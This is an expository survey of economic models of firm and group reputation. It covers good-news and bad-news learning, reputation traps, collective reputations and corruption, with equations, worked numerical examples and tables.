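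After that short stretch the two firms still differ in quality, unless a shock has arrived, and the comparison starts again from wherever reputation has moved. Adding up all the dividends gives

Δ(x) = the expected value of ∫ e^(−(r+λ)t) D(x_t) dt,

where x_t is reputation at time t. The firm discounts the dividends at r because later profits are worth less. It also discounts them at λ, because each shock ends the difference between the two firms. A good product is therefore like an asset that pays a stream of reputational gains until it becomes obsolete.

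The dividend is never negative, because a better reputation never makes a firm worse off. A firm with a high reputation can copy the investment of a firm with a lower one. It then has the same costs and the same chance of good news, and its price is never lower.

If everyone could see quality, investing would be worthwhile whenever c is below λ/(r + λ). No equilibrium has any investment when c is above that limit, and when c is below it, the amount of investment depends on what customers can learn.

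If, for example, λ and r are both 1, the efficient limit is 0.5. With time measured in decades, these values mean a shock every ten years on average and an interest rate of about 10 per cent a year.

### Good news

In the good-news case, a good product has a breakthrough μ times per unit of time on average, and a bad product never does. An actor might win an Oscar, or a biotech company's trial might succeed. A breakthrough proves that the product is good, so reputation jumps to 1. Without one, reputation changes at the rate

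λ(η̃ − x) − μx(1 − x).

The second term is negative because customers treat silence as mildly bad news. With λ and μ both at 1, a firm with a reputation of 0.5 gains 0.25 per unit of time during a silence if customers expect it to invest, and loses 0.75 if they expect it to shirk.

The dividend is μ times the value the firm gains when its reputation jumps to 1. A firm with a reputation of 0.1 gains a lot from the jump, but one with a reputation of 0.95 gains very little. The incentive to invest therefore falls as reputation rises, and in every equilibrium the firm invests below some cutoff x* and shirks above it. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this a work-shirk equilibrium.

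The firm's reputation therefore moves in a cycle. After a breakthrough, the firm stops investing and earns from its existing reputation, which declines to the cutoff. The firm then invests just enough to keep its reputation steady until another breakthrough returns it to 1. With λ, μ and r all at 1 and a cost of 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.25. Without further breakthroughs, the decline from 1 to the cutoff takes almost one unit of time, or about ten years if a unit is a decade. The firm then invests at 43 per cent of the full level. Firms that start with reputations of 0.05 and 0.9 end up in the same cycle, so the process is ergodic.

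The equilibrium is unique if λ is at least as large as μ. To see why, suppose customers expect the firm to keep investing up to a higher cutoff. Its reputation then does not fall as far during a silence. This helps a firm with a bad product more than one with a good product, because a breakthrough can never rescue a bad product. The value of quality falls, so the firm wants to stop investing at a lower reputation. The firm's preferred cutoff therefore falls as the expected cutoff rises, and the two can be equal at only one point.

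### Bad news

Now suppose that a bad product suffers a breakdown μ times per unit of time on average, while a good product never does. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's examples include exploding computer batteries and malpractice suits against doctors. A breakdown proves that the product is bad, and reputation drops to 0. Without one, reputation changes at the rate

λ(η̃ − x) + μx(1 − x),

so silence is now good news.

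The dividend is μ times the value that a breakdown would destroy. A good product works as insurance, which is worth more to a firm with more to lose. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out in a 2009 version of their paper that when Dell recalled the Sony batteries in four million laptops in 2006, the *Financial Times* suggested that the damage could be deeper for Sony, which had the better reputation for quality. Incentives to invest rise with reputation, and every equilibrium is a shirk-work equilibrium, in which the firm shirks below a cutoff reputation and invests above it.

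The direction is easy to get wrong. *Reputational Incentives and Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009), an April draft of the same work, swapped the two cases in its abstract but had them right in the main text.

When λ is at least μ, a firm that starts below the cutoff shirks, customers know it, and its reputation falls towards 0. Eventually its product is bad and a breakdown removes whatever reputation is left. A firm that starts above the cutoff invests, and its reputation rises towards 1 unless a breakdown happens first.

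A firm above the cutoff can have a breakdown only if its product was bad at the start and no shock has yet replaced it. Suppose a firm starts with a reputation of 0.7, above the cutoff, and λ equals μ. There is a 70 per cent chance that its product is good, in which case it will never have a breakdown. If the product is bad, a breakdown and a shock are equally likely to come first. The firm therefore has an 85 per cent chance of ending with a reputation of 1 and a 15 per cent chance of ending with a reputation of 0. A firm that starts just below the cutoff has no chance of ending at 1.

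Once reputation is 0 it cannot recover. Customers expect no investment, so they don't expect the next shock to produce a good product. They are also certain that the current product is bad, so a lack of news doesn't change their belief. A firm would therefore gain nothing by secretly starting to invest.

An outsider who wanted to rescue such a firm would therefore have to pay for its investment and make sure customers knew about the payment. In the trust-stock example, paying for the cooperation was enough. With λ and μ at 1 and a cutoff of 0.6, reputation would take about 0.69 units of time to climb from 0 to the cutoff if no breakdown occurred. After that, the firm would keep investing without help.

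### Why a whole range of cutoffs is possible

Under bad news, the firm's incentive to invest jumps at the cutoff. Suppose again that λ is at least μ, and that customers expect investment above x* and shirking below it. The reputation of a firm just above x* is heading for 1, so the firm has a lot to lose from a breakdown. The reputation of a firm just below x* is heading for 0, so a breakdown only speeds up the decline. The value of quality is therefore clearly higher just above the cutoff, even though the two firms have almost the same reputation.

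Let λΔ⁻ be the benefit of investing at x* if customers expect a firm there to shirk, and λΔ⁺ the benefit if they expect it to invest. Since incentives rise with reputation on both sides, x* is an equilibrium cutoff whenever

λΔ⁻ ≤ c ≤ λΔ⁺.

The firm then wants to invest if customers expect it to invest, and to shirk if they expect it to shirk. Under good news, the firm is indifferent between the two at the cutoff, and this determines the cutoff. With bad news, the firm need not be indifferent there, so the cost can lie anywhere in the gap.

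It remains to show that some cutoffs satisfy both inequalities. Both benefits rise continuously with x*. Consider the highest cutoff, x* = 1. A firm with a good product and a reputation of 1 earns 1 − c forever, which is worth (1 − c)/r. With a bad product, it loses all of this if a breakdown arrives before the next shock, and the discounted probability of that is μ/(r + λ + μ). The benefit λΔ⁺ at x* = 1 is therefore λμ(1 − c)/(r(r + λ + μ)). Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn assume that it exceeds the cost:

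λμ(1 − c)/(r(r + λ + μ)) > c.

If λΔ⁻ at x* = 1 is below c, cutoffs of 1 and slightly less satisfy both inequalities. If it is above c, λΔ⁻ must fall to c at some lower cutoff, because it is 0 at a cutoff of 0. At that cutoff λΔ⁺ is still above c, since it is always larger than λΔ⁻, and both inequalities hold there and at slightly lower cutoffs. Either way, there is an interval of equilibrium cutoffs.

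With λ, μ and r all at 1, the condition becomes (1 − c)/3 > c, or c < 0.25. Investment is efficient up to c = 0.5, so when c is between 0.25 and 0.5, investment would be worthwhile but no equilibrium delivers it. At these values, the formulas give the following results.

| Cost of investment | Good news: firm invests | Bad news: firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.49 | Above a cutoff that can be anywhere up to 0.24 |
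| 0.10 | Below 0.25 | Above a cutoff that can be anywhere up to 0.61 |
| 0.20 | Never | Above a cutoff that can be anywhere from 0.23 to 1 |
| 0.30 | Never | Never |

The bad-news column has both kinds of multiplicity, because there are many equilibria and each one with a cutoff between 0 and 1 has two long-run levels.

Suppose two firms each have a cost of 0.1 and a reputation of 0.3. One firm's customers expect it to invest at reputations of 0.2 and above, while the other's expect investment only at 0.5 and above. The first firm invests and has a 65 per cent chance of ending with a reputation of 1, while the second shirks and is certain to end at 0.

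At some reputation levels, expectations do not affect whether a firm invests. With a cost of 0.1, a firm with a reputation above 0.61 invests in every equilibrium. With a cost of 0.2, a firm with a reputation below 0.23 shirks in every equilibrium. Similarly, no pair of partners in the shared-trust example could cooperate below a trust level of 0.485. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest that firms may advertise to shape expectations, although their model does not include marketing.

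If breakdowns are more frequent than shocks (μ > λ), the absence of a breakdown is such good news that it can raise a low reputation even when customers expect shirking. Until a breakdown occurs, the reputation of a firm expected to shirk moves towards 1 − λ/μ, which is 0.5 if μ is twice λ.

If the cutoff is higher than that, a firm below it is still trapped, and there is again a continuum of equilibria. With a lower cutoff, a shirking firm's reputation can rise past it if the firm avoids a breakdown. At most one equilibrium of this "permeable" kind exists. In it, a firm that starts with a low reputation has worse chances but can still rise above the cutoff.

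### When news proves nothing

Most news is weaker than this, because even good products sometimes fail. If failures are twice as common for bad products as for good ones, one failure lowers a reputation of 0.5 to 0.33, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.98 and 0.01 only to 0.005. Customers who are nearly certain hardly react to news, so the reputational dividend is close to zero at both extremes and largest in between.

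Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn explain why a firm may invest when its reputation is close to 0 but not when it is close to 1, even though news has little effect at both ends. If customers expect investment from a firm whose reputation is close to 1, the reputation stays there, news continues to have little effect, and the firm has no reason to invest. If they expect investment from a firm whose reputation is close to 0, the reputation drifts up into the middle range, where news has a large effect. The firm is willing to invest now because its product may still be good when its reputation reaches that range.

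When the cost of investment is low enough, there is a work-shirk equilibrium in which the starting reputation has no lasting effect. In one numerical example, customers learn from a steady flow of noisy information, such as consumer reports, and the cost of investment is 0.01. The firm invests whenever its reputation is below 0.90.

The working paper proves this result for all the types of noisy news it considers, including steady flows. The published result covers a class of processes in which news arrives as separate events. For a narrower class, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also show that in every equilibrium the firm invests at all low and intermediate reputations and shirks at the top.

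Whether other equilibria exist at low cost depends on a condition called HOPE in the working paper, which requires that a firm's reputation have some chance of rising even while customers believe the firm is shirking. A steady flow of noisy information meets the condition, and so do breakthroughs, since either can bring favourable news at any time. The condition is harder to meet if the only news is bad. The absence of news must then raise a low reputation faster than customers' belief that the firm is shirking lowers it, so the breakdown rate of bad products must exceed that of good products by more than λ.

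Under this condition, the equilibrium is essentially unique when costs are low. If there were a shirking zone, a firm just below its upper edge would know that a little luck could carry it into the region where customers expect investment. That would make quality valuable to the firm, so it would invest, and the shirking zone would unravel.

Without the condition, the firm cannot recover by luck, and customers' pessimism is self-fulfilling. The work-shirk equilibrium then coexists with a continuum of shirk-work-shirk equilibria, in which the firm shirks at low reputations, invests at intermediate ones and shirks again at high ones. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call the low region a shirk-hole because a firm that enters it never leaves.

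A firm has the strongest incentive to invest when its reputation is just above the level at which it would stop investing. A well-regarded firm that has one breakdown may start investing heavily because another would push its reputation below that level, while a firm that has several breakdowns stops investing.

These equilibria look like those under perfect bad news, but their long-run behaviour is different. A good product can now fail too, so a run of bad luck can trap any firm at a low reputation, however high its reputation was and however much it invests. This eventually happens to every firm, so there is only one long-run level, and a good start only delays the fall, perhaps for a very long time. A permanent split between good and bad reputations requires a kind of bad news that good firms never receive.

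The low-cost assumption also matters. In a simulation with steady noisy news and a cost of 0.06, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find a shirk-work-shirk equilibrium even though HOPE holds. The firm invests only when its reputation is between 0.910 and 0.958.

In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2010), a firm that can leave the market stops investing as its reputation approaches the level at which it would exit, because it no longer expects to stay in business long enough to benefit.

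### Faster shocks, more news and inspections

As λ grows, quality depends less on past and more on current investment, so the model comes close to an ordinary repeated game. A larger λ helps only under bad news, even though investment pays off sooner.

Under good news, when λ is high, customers' expectations return reputation to the cutoff so quickly that a breakthrough is worth almost nothing. With μ and r both equal to 1, the firm never invests if its cost is above λ/(1 + λ)², which is 0.083 when λ is 10 and 0.0098 when λ is 100. Under bad news, the condition for investment becomes easier to meet as λ rises, and it holds for costs up to about 0.45 when λ is 10. Once λ is high enough, every cutoff above 0 is an equilibrium, because a firm's reputation goes almost instantly to 1 or 0 depending on which side of the cutoff it starts.

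In 1991, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found a similar difference in repeated prisoners' dilemmas where players move very often. Cooperation can survive if the signals point to defection, but not if they point to cooperation. They attributed this to how well the signals detect cheating, whereas here the diverging reputations give the firm its reason to invest.

Customers may also receive both kinds of news. If breakthroughs are more frequent than breakdowns, the incentive to invest falls as reputation rises, as in the good-news case. If λ is also high, investment can end altogether in a market where the fear of breakdowns alone would have sustained it. More information then lowers quality, because a firm that can recover its reputation through a breakthrough is less afraid of losing it.

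If breakdowns are more frequent, incentives still rise with reputation. But when costs are low, occasional breakthroughs are enough to make the firm invest at every reputation, so the trap at 0 disappears. The path dependence in the pure bad-news case therefore arises partly because a firm with a ruined reputation has no way to prove itself.

In all these cases news arrives by itself. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) uses the same model of quality but lets one party pay for information. For example, a donor decides whether to send aid to a country and can inspect how well the country meets the agreed conditions. The donor cannot commit to future decisions, and inspections are the only source of news.

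When trust is high, the donor pays without checking, the recipient makes no effort, and trust declines until the donor starts inspecting at random. When trust is low, the donor stops both payments and inspections, and what happens next can depend on expectations. If neither side expects anything from the other, the recipient makes no effort, the donor never inspects again, and the relationship ends. If the donor expects reform, trust gradually rises until an inspection is worthwhile, and the recipient works hard because it expects that inspection. Both outcomes can be equilibria from the same low level of trust, so low trust is not necessarily a trap in this model.

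Cheaper inspections lead the donor to inspect more often, which reduces what the recipient gets out of the relationship and can remove the equilibria in which it makes an effort. Achim and Knoepfle find that voluntary reports from the recipient can help when trust is low and both sides want to coordinate on recovery. Reports do not help when trust is high, because the donor wants effort and the recipient would rather rely on the trust it already has.

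## When a bad reputation hides good conduct

In many markets, news about a seller comes from its customers, so a seller whom nobody trusts has few chances to show good work. Levine (2021) models this in *The Reputation Trap* with a seller who faces a series of customers. For a range of costs, the model has only one equilibrium, in which a seller with a good reputation works to keep it, while an identical seller with a bad reputation does not try to repair it. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's bad-news case, by contrast, such a trap was one of many equilibria.

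### The entry game

In each period a seller decides whether to make an effort and a customer decides whether to buy, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Effort costs the seller c, which is between 0 and 1. A sale earns the seller 1, with or without effort. A customer who buys gains V if the seller made the effort and loses 1 if not, and a customer who stays away gets 0.

The seller stays in business for another period with probability δ. Otherwise a new seller takes over, and customers do not notice the change. Sellers care only about their own time in business, so δ works as a discount factor. At δ = 0.9, a seller lasts ten periods on average.

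There are three types of seller. A good type always makes the effort, a bad type never does, and a normal type does whatever is most profitable. The good and bad types are behavioural types, but Levine also interprets them as events, such as circumstances that force a business to be honest for a while. Sellers keep their type for life, and a new seller nearly always has the same type as the seller it replaces.

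Each customer sees one report about the previous period. If the previous customer bought, the report shows whether the seller made the effort. If the previous customer stayed away, the report shows the seller's choice with probability π and is otherwise blank. A new seller inherits the report on the old one.

Levine suggests thinking of "staying away" as making one trial purchase and of "buying" as making many. Each purchase reveals the seller's conduct with probability π. If π is 0.2, 10 purchases reveal it 89 per cent of the time and 20 purchases 99 per cent. In the model, buying always reveals it, but the main result also holds if the number of purchases is large and finite.

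### When effort pays

Suppose customers buy after a good report and stay away after a bad or blank one. Let p be the chance that effort today leads to a good report tomorrow. It is 1 if today's customer buys and π if not. A seller who has a good report and keeps making the effort earns 1 − c in every period. Measured as an average per period, the gain G from making the effort until a good report appears satisfies

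G = −(1 − δ)c + δp(1 − c) + δ(1 − p)G.

The seller pays c now. With probability p the effort succeeds and brings 1 − c per period from then on, and with probability 1 − p the seller is back at the start. Solving for G gives

G = (δp(1 − c) − (1 − δ)c)/(1 − δ(1 − p)),

which is positive if c is less than δp/(1 − δ + δp). When customers buy, p is 1 and the limit is δ. When they stay away, p is π and the limit is δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), which is lower. If types change rarely enough, the model has exactly one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and what a normal seller does in it depends on the cost:

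- If c is above δ, the seller never makes the effort.
- If c is between δπ/(1 − δ + δπ) and δ, the seller makes the effort only after a good report. This is the reputation trap.
- If c is below δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), the seller always makes the effort.

In all three cases customers buy only after a good report, and they are right to do so. In the trap, a good report comes from a good type or from a normal seller who will keep working, while a bad one comes from a bad type or from a normal seller who has given up. A blank report means that the previous customer stayed away after seeing a bad or blank report, so any run of blank reports must have started after a bad one.

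With δ = 0.9, π = 0.2 and c = 0.7, a seller with a good report earns 0.3 per period for ten periods on average, or 3 in total. Effort costs this seller 0.7 today and protects expected future earnings of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Effort also costs a seller with a bad report 0.7, but it brings in only 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 on average, because it will probably go unnoticed.

Other costs give these results at the same δ and π:

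| Cost of effort | When a normal seller makes the effort | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Never | None |
| 0.643 to 0.9 | Only after a good report | None |
| 0.523 to 0.643 | Always | None |
| Below 0.523 | Always | Some with randomising, if most sellers are normal |

With the cost fixed at 0.7 and π still at 0.2, the outcome depends on δ. When δ is below 0.7, no normal seller makes the effort. When it is between 0.7 and about 0.92, the trap is the only equilibrium. Above that, every normal seller makes the effort, even after a bad report. The trap range includes sellers who last 12 periods on average but not those who last 13. As in the trust-stock example, the past matters most at intermediate levels of patience.

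### One old event and two different lives

Suppose two normal sellers have the same costs and the same δ, but one took over a business with a good report and the other took over one with a bad report. The first earns 0.3 in every period and the second earns nothing. The reports may contain no information about the current owners. The difference in earnings depends on whether the last behavioural type to run each business, perhaps many owners ago, was good or bad.

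A trapped business can eventually escape, because types keep changing. Suppose that in each period a business of any type has a 0.01 per cent chance of turning into each of the other two types, which is rare enough for Levine's theorem if V is 1. A trapped business escapes only when a good type takes over, which happens after 10,000 periods on average, or about 1,000 owners. A business with a good report also keeps it for 10,000 periods on average, until a bad type takes over.

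The process is therefore ergodic, and in the very long run each business has a good report about half the time. But a business has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the same report through 100 owners.

Outside help can work much faster. A payment of just over 0.16 per period, conditional on effort, closes the gap between 0.7 and 0.54. The effort takes five periods on average to show up in a report, and after that the seller keeps working without help. Customers don't need to know about the payment, because the report shows the effort itself, whereas in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model they did need to know. Better information also helps in Levine's model. If π rises from 0.2 to 0.26, a seller with a bad report starts to make the effort without help.

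### How behavioural types remove other equilibria

Without behavioural types, the same game has several equilibria whenever c is below δ. In one, no customer ever buys and no seller ever makes the effort. The trap is another equilibrium, and Levine notes that sellers always making the effort is also consistent with a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium with no trade can't exist when some sellers are good types. If normal sellers never made the effort, nearly every good report would come from a good type, so customers would buy after seeing one. A normal seller who inherited a good report would then want to make the effort to keep it.

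Bad types rule out constant effort when the cost of effort is in the trap range. Without bad types, a seller who always works never gets a bad report, so it does not matter whether working after one would be worthwhile. With bad types, some normal sellers replace a bad type and inherit its bad report, and working is not worthwhile for them.

The remaining case is an equilibrium in which people randomise. If customers bought most of the time, but not always, after a good report, normal sellers would sometimes end up with a blank report, stop making the effort and never get a good report again. In the long run, nearly all good reports would belong to good types, and customers would then always buy after seeing one. So customers can't randomise in this way in equilibrium.

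Levine proves that in any equilibrium with randomising, customers are at least as likely to buy after a blank report as after a good one. That makes a good report much less valuable, so such equilibria exist only if the cost c is below δ/(1 + δ(1 − π)). Above this level, the trap is the only equilibrium wherever it exists. In the example, the level is 0.523 and the trap starts at 0.643, so this condition makes no difference. If π were 0.05, the trap would start at a cost of 0.31 but would be the only equilibrium only above 0.485.

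According to Levine's (2021) *Supplement to "The Reputation Trap"*, below the limit and with nearly all sellers normal, sellers with good reports sometimes shirk and sellers with blank reports sometimes make the effort, so customers learn little from the reports. Each normal seller moves among good, bad and blank reports. A seller who starts with a bad report does better this way than in the trap.

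A randomising equilibrium can be much worse for a seller with a good report than the equilibrium in which normal sellers always work. With π at 0.2, even an extremely patient seller earns less than 0.45 per period in one kind of randomising equilibrium, while constant effort at a cost of 0.1 would earn 0.9. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient sellers does not help here, because customers see only one report and good types are too rare for that report to convince them. If good types are common enough, the randomising equilibria disappear.

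Fishman and Rob's *Is Bigger Better?* (2005) studies reputation without behavioural types. Firms invest to raise the chance of a high-quality product, and some customers tell the next generation which firm they bought from and how long ago it last failed. New customers who hear about a recent failure look for another firm.

In one equilibrium, a firm's investment rises with the time since its last failure. A firm with a long record of success has many customers to lose, while a firm that has just failed must wait several periods before its customer base starts to grow again. In another equilibrium, no firm invests. Customers then expect the same quality from every firm, so a good record attracts nobody.

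Levine cites the model as an example of a trap that is one equilibrium among others, but the model's trap is milder. A firm that has just failed invests less than a successful one, but it still invests something because the first small amount of investment is extremely productive. Such a firm eventually has a run of successes and grows again, so its bad reputation is persistent but not permanent.

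Fishman and Rob also find a way to remove the equilibrium in which no firm invests. If firms that produced high quality last time are better at producing it again, even without investing, customers prefer firms with good records. This gives firms a reason to invest. Good types have a similar effect in Levine's model, because they make a good report valuable even if no normal seller is trying.

### Reputations that firms run down and rebuild

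Other models predict the opposite pattern, in which a seller exploits a good reputation and works to restore a bad one. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu 2011) models customers who have to pay to see a firm's past conduct. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is older than the longest record any customer buys, then exploits its reputation and starts again. Liu's 2006 working paper of the same title finds this cycle in every equilibrium of a wide class of reputation games. Every opportunistic firm in these games therefore goes through periods of bad reputation, and its starting reputation does not determine where it ends up.

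The models differ partly in when shirking is most tempting. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, points out that a seller gains more from shirking when customers trust it in Liu's model and in a later one by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see only the last few periods. Pei assumes the reverse. If effort is worthwhile when few customers trust the seller, it is then even more worthwhile when many do, so a seller never runs down a good reputation only to rebuild it later. In Levine's model, effort costs the same whether or not customers trust the seller, but it is more visible when they buy, which also gives sellers with good reputations a stronger reason to work.

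Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studies a case that looks even more like a trap. In each period, households decide whether to produce, and then the government either taxes them at a normal rate or seizes all their output. A trustworthy government never seizes output, while an opportunistic one does so when it gains from it. Households cannot see which type of government they face, and the type occasionally changes.

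There is a unique Markov perfect equilibrium. After a seizure, households know that the government was opportunistic, and only some of them produce. An opportunistic government then chooses at random whether to seize their output, and each period without a seizure raises trust. After enough of these periods, all households produce, and an opportunistic government seizes everything at the next opportunity.

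Suppose households are willing to produce if the risk of seizure is at most 50 per cent, and each type of government turns into the other with a probability of 1 per cent per period. Just after a seizure, households think there is a 1 per cent chance that the government is trustworthy. If no more seizures happen, this rises to 3, 7, 14, 29 and then 58 per cent. Households are therefore willing to produce again after five periods without a seizure, however patient the government is, and another seizure lowers their estimate to 1 per cent again.

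Lasting distrust is impossible in this equilibrium because restraint is cheap when nobody trusts the government. If no household produced, there would be nothing to seize, so an opportunistic government could hold back at no cost and gain a reputation for being trustworthy. Phelan assumes that households can see this restraint even when almost nobody produces. In Levine's model a seller without customers still has to pay c, and most of the effort goes unseen. (Phelan's game also has equilibria in which behaviour depends on more than the current level of trust. In one of them, nobody produces for several periods after a seizure, whatever the government does.)

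### What the trap depends on

Hidden conduct is essential to Levine's result. If π were 1, the lower limit of the trap range, δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), would equal δ, and the range would vanish. The same conclusion is supported by Pei's model, in which short memory alone does not trap patient sellers. Each customer sees only how often the seller shirked in the last few periods, but the record includes periods when nobody bought. Some sellers are a behavioural type that always makes the effort. In every equilibrium, a patient normal seller then earns about as much as if it were bound to make the effort for ever, even if customers see only one period.

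Longer records can even do harm in Pei's model. Suppose a seller shirks once every 20 periods and customers see how many times the seller shirked in the last 20. A customer who sees one lapse does not know when it happened, so she puts the chance that the seller is shirking now at only about 5 per cent and buys. The seller can therefore go on shirking at regular intervals.

The trap also depends on the order of decisions. Levine's seller chooses effort before knowing whether the customer will buy, like a baker who makes bread before the shop opens. A tailor, by contrast, starts work after receiving an order. In the trap range, effort is worthwhile whenever a customer buys, because the customer will then report it. If most tailors with bad reports are normal, customers should therefore order from them despite the reports, since the normal tailors will do good work, and the trap disappears.

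In Levine's example, a government decides whether to expropriate foreign investors after they have invested. The trap should not arise there, even if the government has a bad record. It also disappears if customers can inspect the work before buying, because the seller then has an immediate reason to make the effort.

The trap also depends on the assumption that customers ignore the date. After a bad report and a long series of blank ones, a normal type has probably replaced the bad one. If everybody knew how much time had passed, they could all expect customers to return and normal sellers to work from a particular day. Both sides would then have good reason to do so, and the trap would end.

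Levine excludes this because it requires sellers and customers to agree on exactly when events in the distant past happened. Excluding it is reasonable for strangers who see a single report, and Pei describes the assumption as standard in models with short memories. The assumption is less convincing when somebody can announce a date that everyone hears about, as a shopping centre does when it relaunches with new tenants.

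## Reputations shared by groups and passed between generations

A seller in Levine's model can inherit the bad record of a single business. A newcomer to a police force, a profession or an ethnic group can inherit the reputation of its earlier members, because outsiders cannot fully see what each member has done and so judge members partly by the group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a working paper for an article that appeared in 1996, models this formally. Tirole points out that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders know something about each member's past, but not everything. Outsiders who knew everything would ignore the group, and members would have no reason to protect a good name if outsiders knew nothing.

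### Two levels of corruption in the same society

In each period of Tirole's model, every supplier meets a new buyer, who offers an important job or a minor one. The supplier then behaves honestly or cheats. Compared with the minor job, the important one leaves the buyer g better off if the supplier is honest and ℓ worse off if the supplier cheats. The supplier gains W from getting the important job and an extra G from cheating in either job.

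A share α of suppliers are always honest, a share β always cheat, and a share γ are opportunists, who cheat when it benefits them. A supplier stays in the market for another period with probability λ, and a newcomer replaces each one who leaves. The discount factor δ combines a supplier's patience with the chance of staying.

A buyer who meets a supplier with a dishonest past discovers it with probability x; otherwise the record looks clean. In the simplest version of the model, x is the same after one offence as after ten, so an opportunist who has cheated once keeps cheating. Buyers do not know how long a supplier has been in the market. A habitual cheater's record therefore looks clean to them with probability Y = 1 − λx, where λ is the share of habitual cheaters who have already cheated and the rest are newcomers who have not yet had time to.

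Two steady states can exist side by side, one in which opportunists are honest and one in which they cheat. This requires three conditions:

- (α + γ)g > βYℓ. When opportunists are honest, buyers offer the important job to anybody with a clean record.
- G < δxW. An opportunist whom buyers trust does better by staying honest. Cheating would bring in G in every period, but from the next period on it would cost W with probability x.
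- αg < (β + γ)Yℓ. When opportunists cheat, buyers offer only the minor job, even to suppliers with clean records. A clean record is then worth nothing, so opportunists may as well cheat.

Tirole gives no numerical example, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let 20 per cent of suppliers be honest, 20 per cent dishonest and 60 per cent opportunists. A period is a year, and a supplier works for 20 years on average (λ = 0.95). Let δ = 0.9, x = 0.5, W = 1 and G = 0.3. A buyer loses twice as much from misplaced trust as they gain from justified trust, so they offer the important job only if the chance of honesty is above two thirds.

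All three conditions hold. The same people with the same incentives can be in either an honest or a corrupt steady state. A supplier with a clean record behaves honestly 88 per cent of the time in the honest state, where buyers trust such suppliers, and 32 per cent of the time in the corrupt state, where buyers do not.

### One corrupt year

Suppose the society starts in the honest steady state. For one year, the gain from cheating is so large that every opportunist cheats, and then the gain returns to normal. These opportunists now have tarnished records and will keep cheating until they leave the market.

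Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers cannot tell them apart from older suppliers whose offences have stayed hidden. Even if every new opportunist were honest, a supplier with a clean record would be honest with a probability of only 37 per cent in the first year after the shock. This probability rises as older suppliers leave, and passes two thirds in the fourteenth year. Let T be the number of years buyers stay suspicious even in this most favourable case. In this example, T is 13.

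A newcomer in the first year therefore has to choose between cheating now and staying honest for 13 years without any reward. Tirole shows that cheating is certainly better if

G(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) > xδ^T W/(1 − δ).

The left side is what the newcomer earns by cheating until year T. The right side is the most that a tarnished record can cost after that. With the example's numbers, the inequality holds for any G above 0.17. (The test is stricter than it needs to be, because it leaves out what a cheater goes on earning after year T. Adding those gains lowers the limit to 0.13.)

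Since G is 0.3, the opportunists who arrive in the first year cheat. Those who arrive in the second year then face a market with just as many tarnished suppliers, so they cheat too, and so does every later generation. Corruption stays high long after everyone who took part in the original scandal has left.

Before the shock, expectations could have supported either steady state. Afterwards, the corrupt steady state is the only equilibrium, so persuading everyone to expect honesty would achieve nothing. The same was true of partners with too little trust in the shared-trust example.

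Two steady states alone are not enough for this. The table shows what happens in the example for different values of x.

| Chance that a buyer learns of past cheating | Steady states | After one corrupt year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Corrupt only | Corruption continues |
| 33% to 67% | Honest and corrupt | Corruption is permanent |
| 68% to 92% | Honest and corrupt | Trust can return |
| Above 92% | Honest only | Trust returns |

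At 80 per cent, for instance, buyers would need to stay suspicious for only three years, which is short enough for newcomers to wait.

Tirole's result also depends on buyers not knowing a supplier's age. If they did, they could see that a supplier in their first year had played no part in the scandal, and each new generation could make its own reputation. Records in the model last for a whole career. Tirole suggests that if evidence disappeared over time, people who had once been corrupt might become honest again.

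### Why a short campaign fails

Now suppose that the government of the corrupt society runs a campaign so tough that no opportunist cheats while it lasts. Newcomers come out of it with clean records, but older suppliers still have tarnished ones and go back to cheating when it ends. Buyers therefore stay suspicious until 13 years after the campaign began. According to Tirole, a one-year campaign is certain to fail if

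G(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−2)) > xδ^(T−1) W/(1 − δ),

which is the earlier condition with one year less to wait.

The same calculation works for longer campaigns. After a campaign of n years, a newcomer with a clean record still has to wait T − n years for buyers' trust. If the gains from cheating after year T are included, cheating is better whenever G exceeds δ^(T−n)xW. In the example, campaigns of up to eight years fail. A nine-year campaign would make recovery possible, but buyers and suppliers would also have to expect honesty, because the corrupt steady state would still be an equilibrium.

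A bad year can thus do permanent damage that a good year cannot repair. Tirole calls this example suggestive and leaves open whether corruption generally rises faster than it falls.

The theory also applies to firms. Customers see only a firm's average quality, but the firm can dismiss workers it catches doing poor work. A job at a firm with a bad reputation pays less, so workers there have less reason to fear dismissal, and quality stays low. Tirole concludes that a firm may have to replace its whole workforce, including the honest workers, to recover from a period of lax management.

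### When conditions keep changing

In Tirole's model, conditions return to normal after the shock and never change again. Levin's *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (2009) lets the cost of good conduct change randomly over time. Levin's workers can also repair a bad record, unlike Tirole's suppliers.

Some workers are productive and can choose to make an effort, while the rest never do. Employers see whether a worker's record is good or bad and set pay equal to the probability that the worker will make an effort, given that record. Suppose half of the workers are productive and a record reflects only the last job. The record is good 90 per cent of the time after high effort and 50 per cent of the time after low effort.

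If productive workers always make an effort, a worker with a good record earns 0.64 and one with a bad record earns 0.17. Effort raises the chance of a good record by 40 percentage points, so it is worth about 0.19 before discounting. If nobody makes an effort, records do not affect pay, and effort is worth nothing. Both patterns are steady states when the cost of effort is between 0 and a little under 0.19. Levin finds that there can also be an intermediate steady state, in which productive workers make an effort only to keep a good record, not to repair a bad one.

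The group's past determines how informative a good record is. In a group that has shirked for years, half of the productive workers and half of the unproductive ones have good records. Employers then learn nothing about a worker from a good record, even if they expect productive workers to start making an effort again. A good record becomes valuable only gradually, as new records replace old ones.

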